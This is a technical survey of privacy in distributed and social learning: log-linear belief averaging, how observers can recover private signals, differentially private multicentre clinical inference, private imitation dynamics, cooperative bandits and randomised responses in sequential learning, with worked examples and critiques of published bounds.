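Agents who want to know which of several hypotheses is true, such as whether a drug works, exchange beliefs instead of estimates. They can update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, but the calculations are often infeasible. Log-linear social learning is simpler: agents average the logarithms of their beliefs, much as DeGroot agents average estimates.

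### Averaging the logarithms of beliefs

Lalitha, Javidi and Sarwate (2014), in *Social Learning and Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, analyse a rule in which each agent, in every round, receives a new private signal, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and sends the result to its neighbours. The agent then averages the logarithms of its own belief and theirs, using fixed weights, and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

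With two hypotheses, 0 and 1, a belief comes down to one number. This is the log-belief ratio λ, the logarithm of the probability of hypothesis 1 divided by that of hypothesis 0. If λ_i(t) is the ratio that agent i sends in round t, then

λ_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij λ_j(t−1) + ℓ_i(t),

where ℓ_i(t) is the log-likelihood ratio of agent i's new signal. The first term is ordinary averaging, and the second is the new evidence. Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015), in *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, combine the averaging and the update in one step, but their agents send the same messages.

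An agent needs to know how likely its own signals are under each hypothesis, but not how likely anyone else's are. In one of Lalitha and colleagues' examples, four hypotheses form a square. One agent can learn only the true hypothesis's column from its signals, and another can learn only its row. By exchanging beliefs, both find the true hypothesis. In general, every agent's belief in a wrong hypothesis shrinks exponentially, as long as at least one agent can use its signals to distinguish that hypothesis from the true one.

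### How beliefs reveal signals

The rule also works backwards. An observer who sees an agent's messages and those of all its neighbours, and who knows the weights, can calculate

ℓ_i(t) = λ_i(t) − Σ_j w_ij λ_j(t−1).

Suppose four clinics on a ring want to know whether a new flu strain has reached their town. Each clinic's daily signal s measures how unusual its patients' symptoms are. The signal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 if the strain has arrived and 0 if not. The log-likelihood ratio is then s²/2 − (s − 1)²/2 = s − ½, so anyone who learns the ratio also learns the signal.

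The clinics start with even odds and use the same weights as the households, ½ for themselves and ¼ for each neighbour. On the first day, A, B and D have signals of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.9, so they send 1.0, −0.3 and 0.4. Each message is the signal minus 0.5, so it already reveals the signal. On the second day, A sends 0.725. The weighted average of the earlier messages was ½ × 1.0 − ¼ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.525. The remaining 0.2 comes from the new evidence, so A's second signal was 0.7.

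An outsider who reads every link can do this every day, and so can B and D if they collude. B alone does not receive D's message, but that message has a weight of only ¼, so B can still estimate A's second signal by guessing that D sent 0. The estimate has a typical error of about 0.3, while the signals vary by about 1.

The ratio does not reveal everything in a large dataset. If a hospital summarises a thousand patient records in one ratio, an observer cannot reconstruct the records from it. With more hypotheses, the observer learns a ratio for each alternative, which narrows down the data further. The observer also has to know the agent's likelihood function to recover the signal from a ratio.

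*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) assumes that agents share their beliefs but keep their signals, likelihoods and rules for combining beliefs private. It proves that agents can still learn the truth when each uses a different rule and changes it over time. Secret, changing rules would make it harder for an observer to compute what an agent would have believed without its new signal, but an observer who knows the rule can do this whether or not the rule is log-linear.

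### Recovering the weights from published beliefs

An observer who does not know the weights may be able to infer them. *Online Graph Learning from Social Interactions* (2022) treats the graph and the signals as hidden and tries to recover the weights from the beliefs that agents exchange.

*Discovering Influencers in Opinion Formation over Social Graphs* (Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2022) solves a harder version of the problem, in which the observer knows nothing about the signals' distribution. The agents give new evidence a small weight δ and old beliefs the weight 1 − δ, which lets them respond if the truth changes.

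The observer subtracts each agent's recent average log-belief ratio from its current one. The resulting deviation is a weighted average of the previous round's deviations, plus random variation from the new signals. The observer therefore looks for the weights that best predict each round's deviations using the previous round's. With these weights, the observer can also estimate how informative each agent's signals are on average.

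In a simulation with 20 agents and five hypotheses, the method recovered the weights almost perfectly when it averaged over 50 rounds. It also identified the three agents who contributed most to learning, although its estimates of some agents' influence were less accurate.

The results of Shumovskaia and colleagues suggest that an observer could recover individual signals, though their paper does not attempt this. An observer who knew the weights could apply the earlier subtraction in every round. It would then have to divide the remainder by δ, which was 0.05 in the simulation, so any error in the predicted part of a message would grow twentyfold.

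The researchers also studied three networks of 20 to 28 Twitter users. They used a language model to rate how positive each user's tweets were about cryptocurrency or the current US president, and treated these ratings as beliefs. The method identified Elon Musk, the journalist Maggie Haberman and the columnist Ben Shapiro as the most influential users. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had built each network around one of these people and otherwise looked for users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Nobody knows the true weights on Twitter, so the test cannot show whether the method recovered them.

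*Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (2023) notes that the method may work poorly because real people do not follow the model closely. Its alternative starts from the known network, assigns weights by a standard rule such as equal weights for everyone a user follows, and then estimates how informative each user is.

### Adding noise to the evidence

In *Differentially Private Distributed Inference for Multicenter Clinical Studies* (2024, revised July 2026), Papachristou and Rahimian adapt log-linear learning for hospitals that cannot pool patient records. The method chooses from a finite list of hypotheses, whereas their earlier one estimates continuous quantities. For differential privacy, two datasets are adjacent if they differ in one patient's data.

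In the main version, each centre has a fixed dataset. For a test with two hypotheses, it computes the log-likelihood ratio of its data, adds Laplace noise once and exchanges beliefs with its neighbours. No new evidence arrives, so the centres use a slightly different rule. Each centre keeps its whole log-belief ratio and adds the weighted average of its own and its neighbours' ratios:

λ_i(t+1) = λ_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij λ_j(t).

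This roughly doubles the ratios in every round. After t rounds, each centre's ratio is close to 2ᵗ/n times the total noisy evidence, where n is the number of centres, so every centre becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis.

The centres may agree on the wrong hypothesis. Suppose five centres have evidence that adds up to 3 in favour of a drug, but the noise they add for privacy adds up to −4. The noisy total is −1, and after ten rounds each centre has a log-belief ratio of about −205. Further rounds would make the centres more certain that the drug does not work, because each round only magnifies the same noisy total.

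Papachristou and Rahimian therefore repeat the process in K runs, with new noise each time. Every run uses the patients' data again, so the centres must divide their privacy budget ε among the runs. They also divide it among the H hypotheses, because each gets its own noise. This raises the noise scale from Δ/ε to KHΔ/ε, where Δ is the most one patient can change the log-likelihood of any hypothesis.

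The centres can combine the runs in two ways:

- **Arithmetic averaging** takes the mean of the probabilities. A hypothesis that wins only one run out of five still has an average probability of about 0.2, so a low threshold keeps it. This suits screening, where missing a real effect is the costlier mistake.
- **Geometric averaging** takes the mean of the logarithms. Strong evidence against a hypothesis in one run can outweigh weak support in several others. Papachristou and Rahimian recommend it for drug approval, where false positives are costlier.

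A third method counts how often each hypothesis passes a threshold and aims to control both errors, but it usually needs more runs.

### What the bounds promise

Suppose m hypotheses fit the combined data equally well and r others fit it less well. Papachristou and Rahimian give these minimum numbers of runs to keep the probability of an error below η, assuming each run lasts long enough.

| Method | Error it limits | Runs needed, K |
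|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic averaging | Leaving out a best hypothesis | r log(m/η) |
| Geometric averaging | Keeping a worse hypothesis | m log(r/η) |
| Two thresholds | Both | log(max{m, r}/η) / (2π²) |

Here π is a safety margin that the designer chooses. With two hypotheses and η = 0.05, the first two methods need three runs. The third needs 38 if π is 0.2.

For geometric averaging, the number of rounds in each run must be at least the larger of

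log₂(2ρn/l) and log(H²(n−1)(nΓ + V) / (2ηρ√K)) / log(1/a).

The first expression is the time it takes for the evidence to reach a chosen confidence level ρ, where l is the smallest gap between a best hypothesis and a worse one. The second is the time it takes for the centres to agree. Γ is the largest absolute log-likelihood, V is the sum of the centres' noise standard deviations, and a is the second eigenvalue of (W + I)/2, where I is the identity matrix. With this many rounds, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2η.

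The bounds, under which a smaller ε increases V but adds only a few rounds, cannot hold in every case. Suppose one patient's data determine which of two hypotheses fits better. Any ε-differentially private method that selects one hypothesis must then be wrong with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε) for one of the two datasets that differ only in that patient's data, however many runs the centres make. This follows from the argument that ruled out exact private averages.

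The proof contains two mistakes. If the noise is much stronger than the evidence, a run favors the better of two hypotheses about half the time, but the proof's formula gives a probability of 1. With three runs, arithmetic averaging could therefore miss the better hypothesis in one case out of eight, not one in 20.

The other mistake is in the proof for geometric averaging, which assumes that losing a single run eliminates a hypothesis. But the centres rescale their beliefs after averaging, so the average evidence over all runs decides the result. Splitting the budget across runs adds more noise than averaging removes, as it does when agents announce the same reading many times. With K runs, the result has √K times as much noise as a single run with the whole budget, so four runs double the noise. For two hypotheses, repeating the process therefore makes geometric averaging less accurate.

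When new patients keep arriving, the centres do not need repeated runs, because the noise averages out over time, as it does in online estimation. An observer who subtracts old beliefs from new ones recovers only a noisy log-likelihood ratio. The slowdown from privacy is also more visible here, because the bound on the number of rounds contains a term proportional to 1/ε.

### Results on clinical data

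Papachristou and Rahimian tested their method on data from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs. They divided the patients at random among five simulated centres and compared didanosine with the older drug zidovudine. One centre's data gave a p-value of 0.11, too weak to establish a difference, while the pooled data gave a p-value below 0.001. After adjusting for age, weight and other factors, the pooled analysis found that didanosine reduced the risk of death at any given time by about 39 per cent.

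Protecting these data requires a lot of noise. The standard survival model compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk at that time, so one patient can affect many terms of the log-likelihood. The researchers' upper bound on this effect grows with the number of patients, so they restrict each centre's log-likelihood ratio to between −C and C and add Laplace noise with scale 2CK/ε.

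Even if all five centres reach the cap, their evidence adds up to only 5C. With two runs and ε = 1, the noise in the combined geometric result has a standard deviation of about 8.9C, so the test cannot be reliable at that budget, whatever the value of C. At ε = 10 the standard deviation falls to 0.9C, but such a large budget offers almost no privacy.

The experiments fit this calculation. The private beliefs approached the non-private ones as ε rose from 0.1 to 10, and the results barely changed when the centres had different sizes and age profiles. The researchers used only two runs, fewer than their bounds require.

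They repeated the analysis with 1,631 patients who had received immunotherapy for advanced cancer. In the pooled data, patients whose tumours had many mutations had a 46 per cent lower risk of death. One centre with a fifth of the patients estimated 38 per cent, with much more uncertainty. The private test needed an ε of about 5 to detect the effect as reliably as the non-private test. The HIV trial needed a considerably larger ε because it had fewer patients and a weaker effect.

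Dividing the data makes an effect harder to detect, even without noise. If the size of the effect is not specified in advance, each centre estimates it separately, which adds chance variation to the combined test statistic. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, this statistic must exceed about 11.8 for five centres, compared with 3.8 for pooled data. The threshold of 11.8 also makes no allowance for privacy noise, so a small ε could push the false positive rate above 5 per cent.

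### Comparisons with encryption and gradient methods

The method took between about 0.01 and 10 seconds for networks of 3 to 96 centres. Papachristou and Rahimian report that this is 10 to 1,000 times faster than a method based on homomorphic encryption by Froelicher and colleagues. They compared their running times with published ones because the most recent encryption methods have no open-source code. They acknowledge that the two approaches offer different kinds of protection. The encrypted method adds no privacy noise to its answer, while the noise in their method may make its answer inaccurate. The timing tests used an ε of 1 or less, and a survival test with five centres would be unreliable at that level.

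They also report errors up to 100 times smaller than those of a private gradient method by Rizk and colleagues. One reason, as in their earlier comparison with this method, is that the gradient method has to divide its privacy budget among all rounds. Another is that, with the settings used in the comparison, the gradient method would have failed even without noise. Its learning rate was 0.001 and each gradient was at most 2, so its estimate could move by no more than 0.03 in 15 rounds, while the drug effect being estimated was −0.49 on the same scale.

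### Hospitals or organisations?

The largest experiment simulated a genetic study in the New York City area, with 84 hospitals belonging to 16 organisations. Papachristou and Rahimian generated data for 25,000 people and assigned them to hospitals in proportion to the number of beds. Of 30 regions of the genome, six affected the trait under study. The researchers compared two ways of taking part:

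- **By organisation:** each organisation pools its hospitals' data, and all 16 organisations exchange beliefs with one another.
- **By hospital:** each of the 84 hospitals takes part separately and exchanges beliefs with its three nearest neighbours.

With a privacy budget ε between 1 and 10, the organisations came close to the power of a fully pooled analysis, and fewer than 5 per cent of their discoveries were false. The hospitals had less power and needed a larger budget. When the budget was too small, power was low and the share of false discoveries was high.

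Organisations did better mainly because fewer participants added noise. The noise a participant adds does not depend on how many people it covers. An average organisation covers about 1,560 people, compared with 300 for a hospital. If every participant adds the same amount, 84 hospitals produce about 2.3 times as much total noise as 16 organisations. In this study, the centres also square their noisy scores. Squared noise is always positive, so it does not cancel out, and it inflates the results of small hospitals most.

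The sparse hospital network also spreads information more slowly, but the organisations' advantage did not depend on this. It persisted when the researchers linked all the hospitals to one another, and when they arranged the organisations in a star.

Papachristou and Rahimian recommend that hospitals pool data within their organisation first, since many already have the necessary approvals. Patients then have to trust the organisation with their raw data, much as they would trust a curator, because the privacy guarantee applies only to what leaves the organisation.

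The privacy loss may also be higher than the stated budgets. The noise formula accounts for the two runs but not for the 30 regions. If the centres apply it to each region separately, an ε of 1 becomes 30 for each person. The privacy proof also assumes that replacing one person leaves everyone else's contribution unchanged, but each contribution depends on averages for the whole centre.

### Sharing only part of a belief

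Agents could also try to protect their signals by sending less. In *Social Learning with Partial Information Sharing* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020), agents share only the probability they give to one hypothesis. Weather stations, for example, might share the probability they give to sun, but not how they divide the rest between rain, cloud and snow. Their neighbours assume an equal split.

If the shared hypothesis is true, the agents still learn this, but they can reliably reject a false one only if it differs enough from the truth. Otherwise, the whole network may come to believe it. In a second version of the rule, each agent combines its neighbours' partial beliefs with its own complete belief.

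Bordignon and colleagues designed the method to reduce communication, and it does not reliably protect signals. With two hypotheses, sharing the probability of one reveals the whole belief. With three, the protection depends on which hypothesis's probability the agents share. Suppose a signal has standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1, and an agent starts with equal beliefs. If it shares its belief that the mean is 0, signals of 2 and −2 produce the same message, so an observer learns the size of the signal but not its sign. If it shares its belief that the mean is 1, every signal produces a different message. The observer can then work out the signal, reconstruct the agent's complete belief and repeat the calculation in the next round, provided that it also sees the neighbours' messages.

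Agents in *Belief Samples Are All You Need For Social Learning* (2024) send even less. Each declares a single hypothesis per round, and its neighbours count how often it has declared each one. If a clinic in the flu example chose its first declaration at random according to its belief, its chance of declaring that the strain had arrived would be 38 per cent after a signal of 0 and 62 per cent after a signal of 1. That declaration would reveal little about the signal, but the signal continues to influence the clinic's belief, so later declarations would reveal more.

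## Learning the best option from other agents' choices

Agents who exchange beliefs need to assign a probability to every hypothesis. People often learn more simply, by copying a choice that is popular and seems to work. *A Distributed Privacy-Preserving Learning Dynamics in General Social Networks* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how a group can find the best of several options this way when each agent wants to keep its choices private.

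Suppose 1,000 households each choose a fixed, night or variable electricity tariff every month. Each month a tariff turns out either cheap or expensive, and any household can check which. Tariff j is cheap with unknown probability η_j. The households choose repeatedly, unlike agents who each act once in sequence.

### Copying what is popular

Tao and colleagues build on an imitation rule that Celis, Krafft and Vishnoi (2017), in *A Distributed Learning Dynamics in Social Groups*, analyse without privacy. In every round, each agent takes two steps:

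1. It samples an option to consider. With a small probability μ, it picks one at random. Otherwise it copies a random agent from among those who adopted something in the last round, so it considers option j with a probability equal to that option's popularity, Q_j.
2. It checks the option's latest signal. If the signal is good, the agent adopts the option with probability p, which is slightly above ½. If the signal is bad, it adopts the option with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it adopts nothing in this round.

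No agent remembers earlier rounds, but the popularity of the options preserves what the group has learned. In a very large group with M options, the new popularity of option j is proportional to

((1 − μ)Q_j + μ/M) × p after a good signal, or × (1 − p) after a bad one.

Suppose p is 0.6 and two options are equally popular. If one has a good signal and the other a bad one, their shares move to about 60 and 40 per cent. A second round with the same signals moves them to about 69 and 31 per cent. Celis and colleagues point out that this update rule is a version of multiplicative weights, a standard method in which a single learner keeps a weight for every option.

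They measure performance by average regret, which is how much less often the group's choices turn out well than the best option does. If option 1 is the best and Φ_j(r) is 1 when option j has a good signal in round r, the regret over R rounds is

η₁ − (1/R) Σ_r Σ_j E[Q_j(r−1) Φ_j(r)].

The imitation rule assumes that any agent can observe any other. In a network, agents hear only from their neighbours, and an agent can copy a neighbour only if that neighbour reveals its choice.

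### The four stages

Tao and colleagues solve both problems with an algorithm that has four stages in every round.

In the perturbing stage, an agent writes its last choice as a list with a 1 for the option it adopted and a 0 for every other option. It keeps each entry with probability

e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) + 1)

and flips it otherwise, which is randomised response applied to each entry. If ε is 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, the agent keeps each entry three times in four. A household on the fixed tariff then sends the list (1, 0, 0) with probability 27/64, while a household on the night tariff sends it with probability 3/64. The ratio is 9, which is e^ε. Each entry gets half the privacy budget because the lists for two different choices differ in two places.

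In the disseminating stage, the agent sends out many copies of its noisy list on Metropolis-Hastings random walks. At each step, an agent with d neighbours passes a copy to a neighbour that has d′ neighbours with probability min{1/d, 1/d′}, and otherwise keeps it. These probabilities are the same as the doubly stochastic weights given earlier. They make a copy equally likely to end up with any agent, whereas an ordinary random walk would favour agents with many neighbours.

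The network must be connected and not bipartite, meaning that it can't be split into two groups with every link running from one group to the other. The ring of four is bipartite, so copies would swap between the two groups forever, as the households' estimates did under the same weights.

Tao and colleagues give each walk a number of steps proportional to log N, where N is the number of agents. This is enough only on networks that mix quickly. On a ring of 1,001 agents, a random walk typically needs about 250,000 steps to reach the far side, while log N is about 7.

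In the sampling stage, each agent estimates how popular the options are. If Λ_j is the share of the lists it received that have a 1 for option j, it calculates

max{ ((e^(ε/2) + 1)Λ_j − 1) / (e^(ε/2) − 1), 0 }

and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The formula removes the 1s that flipping is expected to create. With ε = 2 ln 3, it becomes 2Λ_j − ½, or zero if that is negative. The table follows a household that received 100 lists.

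| | Fixed | Night | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True popularity | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Expected share of lists with a 1 | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Actual share in the 100 lists | 52% | 38% | 36% |
| Corrected estimate | 54% | 26% | 22% |
| Rescaled estimate | 53% | 25% | 22% |
| Chance of considering it, with μ = 0.03 | 52% | 26% | 22% |

The adopting stage works as before. If the household considers the night tariff, which was cheap this month, it adopts the tariff with probability p = 0.6. If it doesn't adopt the tariff, it chooses none of the three and stays on its supplier's standard tariff.

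### How many agents and messages learning takes

The results depend on κ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which measures how strongly agents react to a signal. Celis and colleagues prove that the average regret of the original rule is at most 6κ after about ln M/κ² rounds if the group is large enough. A smaller κ therefore lowers the regret bound but slows learning.

Tao and colleagues prove the same limit of 6κ for their private version. Each agent sends out h × g(N) copies of its list, where h is at least 176/(1 − p) and g(N) is a number below N that the designer chooses. The main condition is

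g(N) > c² × M^(2 ln 5/κ²) × ln N / κ²,

where

c = 4M(2M + 1) / (μ(1 − p)) × (e^(ε/2) + 1) / (e^(ε/2) − 1).

Privacy increases the number of copies needed through the last fraction in c, which is the factor by which the correction magnifies random errors in Λ_j. This factor rises from 2 at ε = 2.2 to 5.8 at ε = ln 2 and 40 at ε = 0.1. The required number of copies grows with the square of this factor, so lowering ε from ln 2 to 0.1 requires about 47 times as many. The network must also grow, because g(N) has to stay below N.

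No real network is large enough to meet this condition when the regret limit is useful. Regret never exceeds 1, so a limit of 6κ is informative only if κ is below 1/6. Even with two options, the condition then requires more than 10³⁴ agents. Much of the problem comes from the original analysis, which needs roughly M^(1/κ²) agents, or about 70 billion in the same case. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh (2023), in *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning*, object that the original analysis can guarantee average regret approaching zero only if the population grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

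Under a different proposed rule, an agent looks at one random agent's choice and reward, then either copies that choice or keeps its own. Total regret stays bounded no matter how many rounds follow, and all agents settle on the best option within about √N log N rounds, ignoring constants. This result assumes that all agents can contact one another, and the rule has no privacy protection.

Tao and colleagues simulated their algorithm with ten options, p = 0.505 and networks of 1,000 and 10,000 agents. In the main test, with ε = ln 2, regret settled below 6κ = 0.12. Regret was lower when agents sent more copies and higher when ε was smaller. With fewer options, the agents learned faster, but their final regret was almost the same.

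The paper says these settings meet the theorem's conditions, but the formula would require more than 10^8,000 agents. A regret below 0.12 is also a weak test of learning. Agents who choose at random would pass it if the best option gave good signals less than 12 percentage points more often than the average option.

Privacy noise should have been a serious obstacle in the smaller network. About 500 of the 1,000 agents adopt something in each round, and even an agent who reads all 500 lists estimates each option's popularity with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. If everyone has already adopted the best option, the estimates for the other nine should be zero, but they average about 5 per cent each because the formula replaces negative estimates with zero. After rescaling, the best option's popularity falls to about 68 per cent in one round. A good signal raises an option's popularity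 by only 2 per cent relative to an option with a bad signal, far too little to make up the loss.

The random walks also require many messages at this scale. With g(N) = ln²N, one of the two choices in the simulations, each agent who adopted something sends about 23,000 copies into a network of 1,000 agents. If each copy takes seven steps, an average agent handles about 81,000 messages per round. Local differential privacy protects the lists even if everyone reads them, so agents could instead forward every list to the whole network. If each agent has ten neighbours, this would take about 5,000 messages per agent.

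### What the privacy budget covers

The budget ε applies to a single round. For a run of R rounds, Tao and colleagues add up the budgets and get Rε. With p = 0.505 and ten options, their theorem requires at least 35,000 rounds, so the total at ε = ln 2 is about 24,000.

Whether this total matters depends on the secret. If a household wants to hide only its March tariff, the budget for this secret stays at ε by the post-processing theorem, because the household's March report is the only message that uses this choice directly.

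A lasting preference gets much weaker protection. Suppose an observer knows that a household always has the same tariff, either fixed or night. At ε = ln 2, the observer can guess which one correctly 59 per cent of the time from one report, and about 99 per cent of the time from 100 reports. An agent that follows the algorithm has no lasting preference of its own, but when the group settles on one option, most agents choose it repeatedly. The observer can then guess an agent's choice from the option's popularity alone, however much noise that agent's reports contain.

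An agent adds noise to its choice once per round and then copies the result, so every copy of a report contains the same noise. An observer who collects thousands of copies therefore learns no more than from one. Extra copies don't reduce the noise for honest agents either. They help only by letting those agents hear from more of the network.

The privacy guarantee does not cover agents who adopt nothing, because the proof compares only agents who adopted something. Agents who adopt nothing send no report, and their neighbours can notice this. Every copy of a report shows how many steps it has left, so a neighbour can tell which copies have only just set out. If a neighbour normally receives many new copies from a household but receives none this month, it knows that the household adopted none of the three tariffs.

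When p is close to ½, about half the agents adopt nothing in each round, so their silence reveals very little about which option they considered. The fact that an agent adopted nothing could still be sensitive if, for example, the options were treatments for an illness. Agents could hide this by sending a perturbed list of zeros. The same correction and rescaling would work, but the estimates would be noisier.

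*On Differentially Private Federated Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhou and Chowdhury, 2023) identifies a similar leak in a method that lets organisations such as hospitals learn together which treatments work. All the hospitals exchanged data as soon as the new records at any one of them passed a publicly known test. If there were only two hospitals and an exchange happened when one hospital's records had not passed, that hospital could infer that the other's had. This revealed something about the other hospital's patients, even though the data it sent contained noise. Zhou and Chowdhury avoid the leak by fixing the schedule of exchanges in advance.

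Random walks could add privacy by hiding who sent each report. *Network Shuffling* (2022) uses them for this purpose, with agents relaying randomised reports over encrypted channels. Tao and colleagues do not claim this benefit, and the step counts in their messages would reveal the sender to its neighbours.

### Cooperative bandits

Most research on learning the best option studies multi-armed bandits, in which an agent sees only the result of the option it picks. The agent has to balance trying other options against using the one that has done best so far. In cooperative bandits, agents pool what they learn. Researchers usually measure the total regret over all rounds, not the average.

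Without privacy, cooperation helps a great deal. Barnea, Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that on any connected network each agent's regret is at most of the order of

ℛ/m + A² + A√(log T),

where ℛ is the lowest regret a lone agent could achieve, m is the number of agents, A is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. Since ℛ grows in proportion to log T, dividing it by m saves the most in long runs.

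Private versions generally protect the rewards, not the choices. In *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020), agents send noisy average rewards and the exact number of times they have tried each option. An observer can therefore compare successive messages to see which options an agent has chosen.

The four-stage algorithm protects rewards better over time than it protects choices. As an agent gains experience, each reward has less effect on the average, so the privacy loss per message falls. After n trials of an option, that loss is n^(−v/2), where v is between 1 and 1.5. The squares of these losses have a finite sum, so Dubey and Pentland can bound the total loss under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, however long the agents continue.

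Howson, Filippi and Pike-Burke (2024), in *QuACK*, turn any method for a single agent into one for a network. A leader runs the method and tells the other agents which option to choose. They send back their rewards, which the leader stores and uses whenever the method calls for that option again. The total regret of the network is at most

S(mT) + 3 × (sum of all distances to the leader) × (sum of the options' gaps),

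where S(mT) is the regret of a single agent over mT rounds, and an option's gap is how far its average reward falls short of the best one's. Suppose 1,000 agents choose between two options with a gap of 0.1. The second term adds about 0.3 to each agent's regret if they form a star with the leader at its centre, but about 75 if they form a line with the leader in the middle.

If the single-agent method provides local differential privacy, so does the network version. The agents add noise to their rewards but send their choices openly. These choices reveal little about an agent's own data or preferences, because the leader makes them. Chen and Tao also study bandits under local differential privacy, for networks of small connected devices, and report that every agent learns the best option with high probability.

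Zhou and Chowdhury's guarantee covers everything a hospital sends during the run, provided that each patient appears only once. With M hospitals, privacy increases total regret by an amount proportional to M^(3/4) × √(T/ε). The earlier method's analysis gave √(MT/ε), but it included the noise from only one hospital. With 16 hospitals, the corrected figure is twice the original. The hospitals can achieve the lower figure if they trust a third party to shuffle their messages before they reach the server.

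A single trusted learner can protect privacy without performing worse in the long run. *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy* (2025) considers a learner that sees the raw rewards and must hide them only from people who watch its choices. If the best option succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, any ε above about 0.41 leaves the long-run limit on performance unchanged. The rewards vary so much that the learner's choices are already random enough to hide individual rewards.

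Agents can also protect themselves by keeping some results private. In *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025), each agent decides which options to share results about, and some share nothing. At least one agent must be willing to share results for every option. The system pays agents for the results they share and charges the others for using them.

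## Agents who choose how much to reveal

In the methods described so far, agents follow the protocol even when it exposes them. People can instead stay silent, ask for payment or repeat what their friends say. These choices affect what a group learns and what others can learn about people who reported nothing.

### Acting one after another

In sequential learning, each agent in turn sees all earlier actions and one private signal, then makes a single public choice. This choice reveals only which option the agent prefers, while Bayesian agents who exchange probabilities reveal how strong their evidence is.

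*Privacy-Aware Sequential Learning* (Liu and Rahimian, 2025) gives the example of employees who report in turn on whether their company should adopt an AI tool. Their feedback is sensitive because it may show that they are struggling with the tool or that it could replace them. Suppose the tool is equally likely to be useful or useless, and each employee's experience points to the right answer with probability p = 0.7.

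The first employee follows her own experience, so her recommendation reveals it. If the second has the opposite experience, the evidence is balanced and, by assumption, he follows his own, so his recommendation reveals his experience too. If both recommend the tool, the third employee will also recommend it, because one bad experience cannot outweigh two good ones. Her recommendation reveals nothing about her experience, so the fourth employee and all later employees are in the same position. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues described such information cascades in 1992.

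A cascade starts once one recommendation leads the other by two. With p = 0.7, this takes 3.4 reports on average, and the cascade is wrong 16 per cent of the time. The first few employees reveal their experiences completely. Everyone after them has perfect privacy, and the group stops learning, because they copy the leading recommendation whatever their own experience was.

### Randomising the recommendations

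Liu and Rahimian protect the early employees with randomised response. A platform chooses ε in advance, and its software flips each recommendation with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). Employees choose only whether to take part, and they take part if ε is no higher than the privacy loss they will accept.

Later employees know about the flips, so they give each report less weight. Let r be the probability that a report is wrong divided by the probability that it is right. A cascade then starts when one recommendation leads by k, where

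k = ⌊ln((1 − p)/p) / ln r⌋ + 1,

and the brackets mean rounding down. The cascade favours the right answer with probability 1/(1 + r^k). With p = 0.7, this gives the following results.

| ε | Recommendations flipped | Lead needed | Chance of the right answer | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25% | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 1.2 | 23% | 2 | 71% | 3.8 |
| No noise | 0% | 2 | 84% | 3.4 |

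Weakening the protection slightly, from 1.1 to 1.2, makes the final decision less accurate because employees start ignoring their own experiences sooner, even though each report becomes a little more informative. Privacy still reduces accuracy when signals are binary, since no amount of noise leads to more accurate decisions than having no noise.

Noise can still be worthwhile if it persuades more people to report. In one of Liu and Rahimian's simulations, the employees' limits on ε are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and waiting for each employee is as bad as losing one percentage point of accuracy. With p = 0.7, the best ε is about 2.75. At that level, 55 per cent of employees decline to report, so the platform needs about eight employees to get the 3.6 reports required on average.

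### How noise can speed up learning

The results change when signals vary in strength. Suppose each employee's signal is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a mean of 1 if the tool is useful and −1 if it is not. A strong enough signal can outweigh any number of earlier recommendations, so no cascade is permanent and the group eventually learns the truth.

Learning is extremely slow, however. Let l be the public log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the tool given the recommendations so far. Wade Hann-Caruthers and colleagues proved in 2018 that, without noise, l grows only in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of recommendations.

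To see why, suppose σ = 1 and l has reached 10, which means the odds that the tool is useful are 22,000 to 1. An employee recommends against it only if her signal is below −σ²l/2, or −5. The chance of such a signal is about 3 in 100,000 if the tool is useless and one in a billion if it is useful. Almost everyone therefore recommends the tool whether or not it is useful, and each recommendation adds only about 0.00003 to l.

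Liu and Rahimian's "smooth randomised response" flips a recommendation with probability

½ × exp(−ε|s − t|),

where s is the employee's signal and t is the threshold. Signals near the threshold produce almost random reports, while signals far from it rarely lead to a flip.

If the tool is useless, signals are on average two units closer to −5, so flips are more common. If ε = 1 and the tool is useless, 1.5 per cent of employees appear to oppose it, compared with 0.2 per cent if it is useful. Later employees can learn from this difference. If the tool is useful, the average report now adds about 0.009 to l, nearly 300 times as much as without noise.

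This advantage grows with l. Without noise, the information in each report shrinks roughly as exp(−σ²l²/8). With smooth noise, it shrinks only as exp(−εσ²l/2), so l eventually grows as

(2/(εσ²)) × log n.

The noise has to depend on the signal. If the software flipped every recommendation with the same probability, l would still grow in proportion to √(log n), but in the long run it would be about 30 per cent lower than without noise.

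The group can learn even faster if employees have different privacy budgets. If the budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, l grows in proportion to n^(1/4). Employees with a very small ε contribute most of the information in the long run, because their flip rates still depend on whether the tool is useful even when l is large. The table shows roughly how many reports the group needs to reach odds of 22,000 to 1 when σ = 1.

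| What later employees see | Growth of l | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recommendations | √(log n) | 16,000 |
| Recommendations with smooth noise, ε = 1 | log n | 190 |
| Recommendations with smooth noise, ε from 0 to 1 | n^(1/4) | 310 |
| Noisy reports of each employee's own experience, ε = 1 | n | 21 |
| Exact signals | n | 6 |

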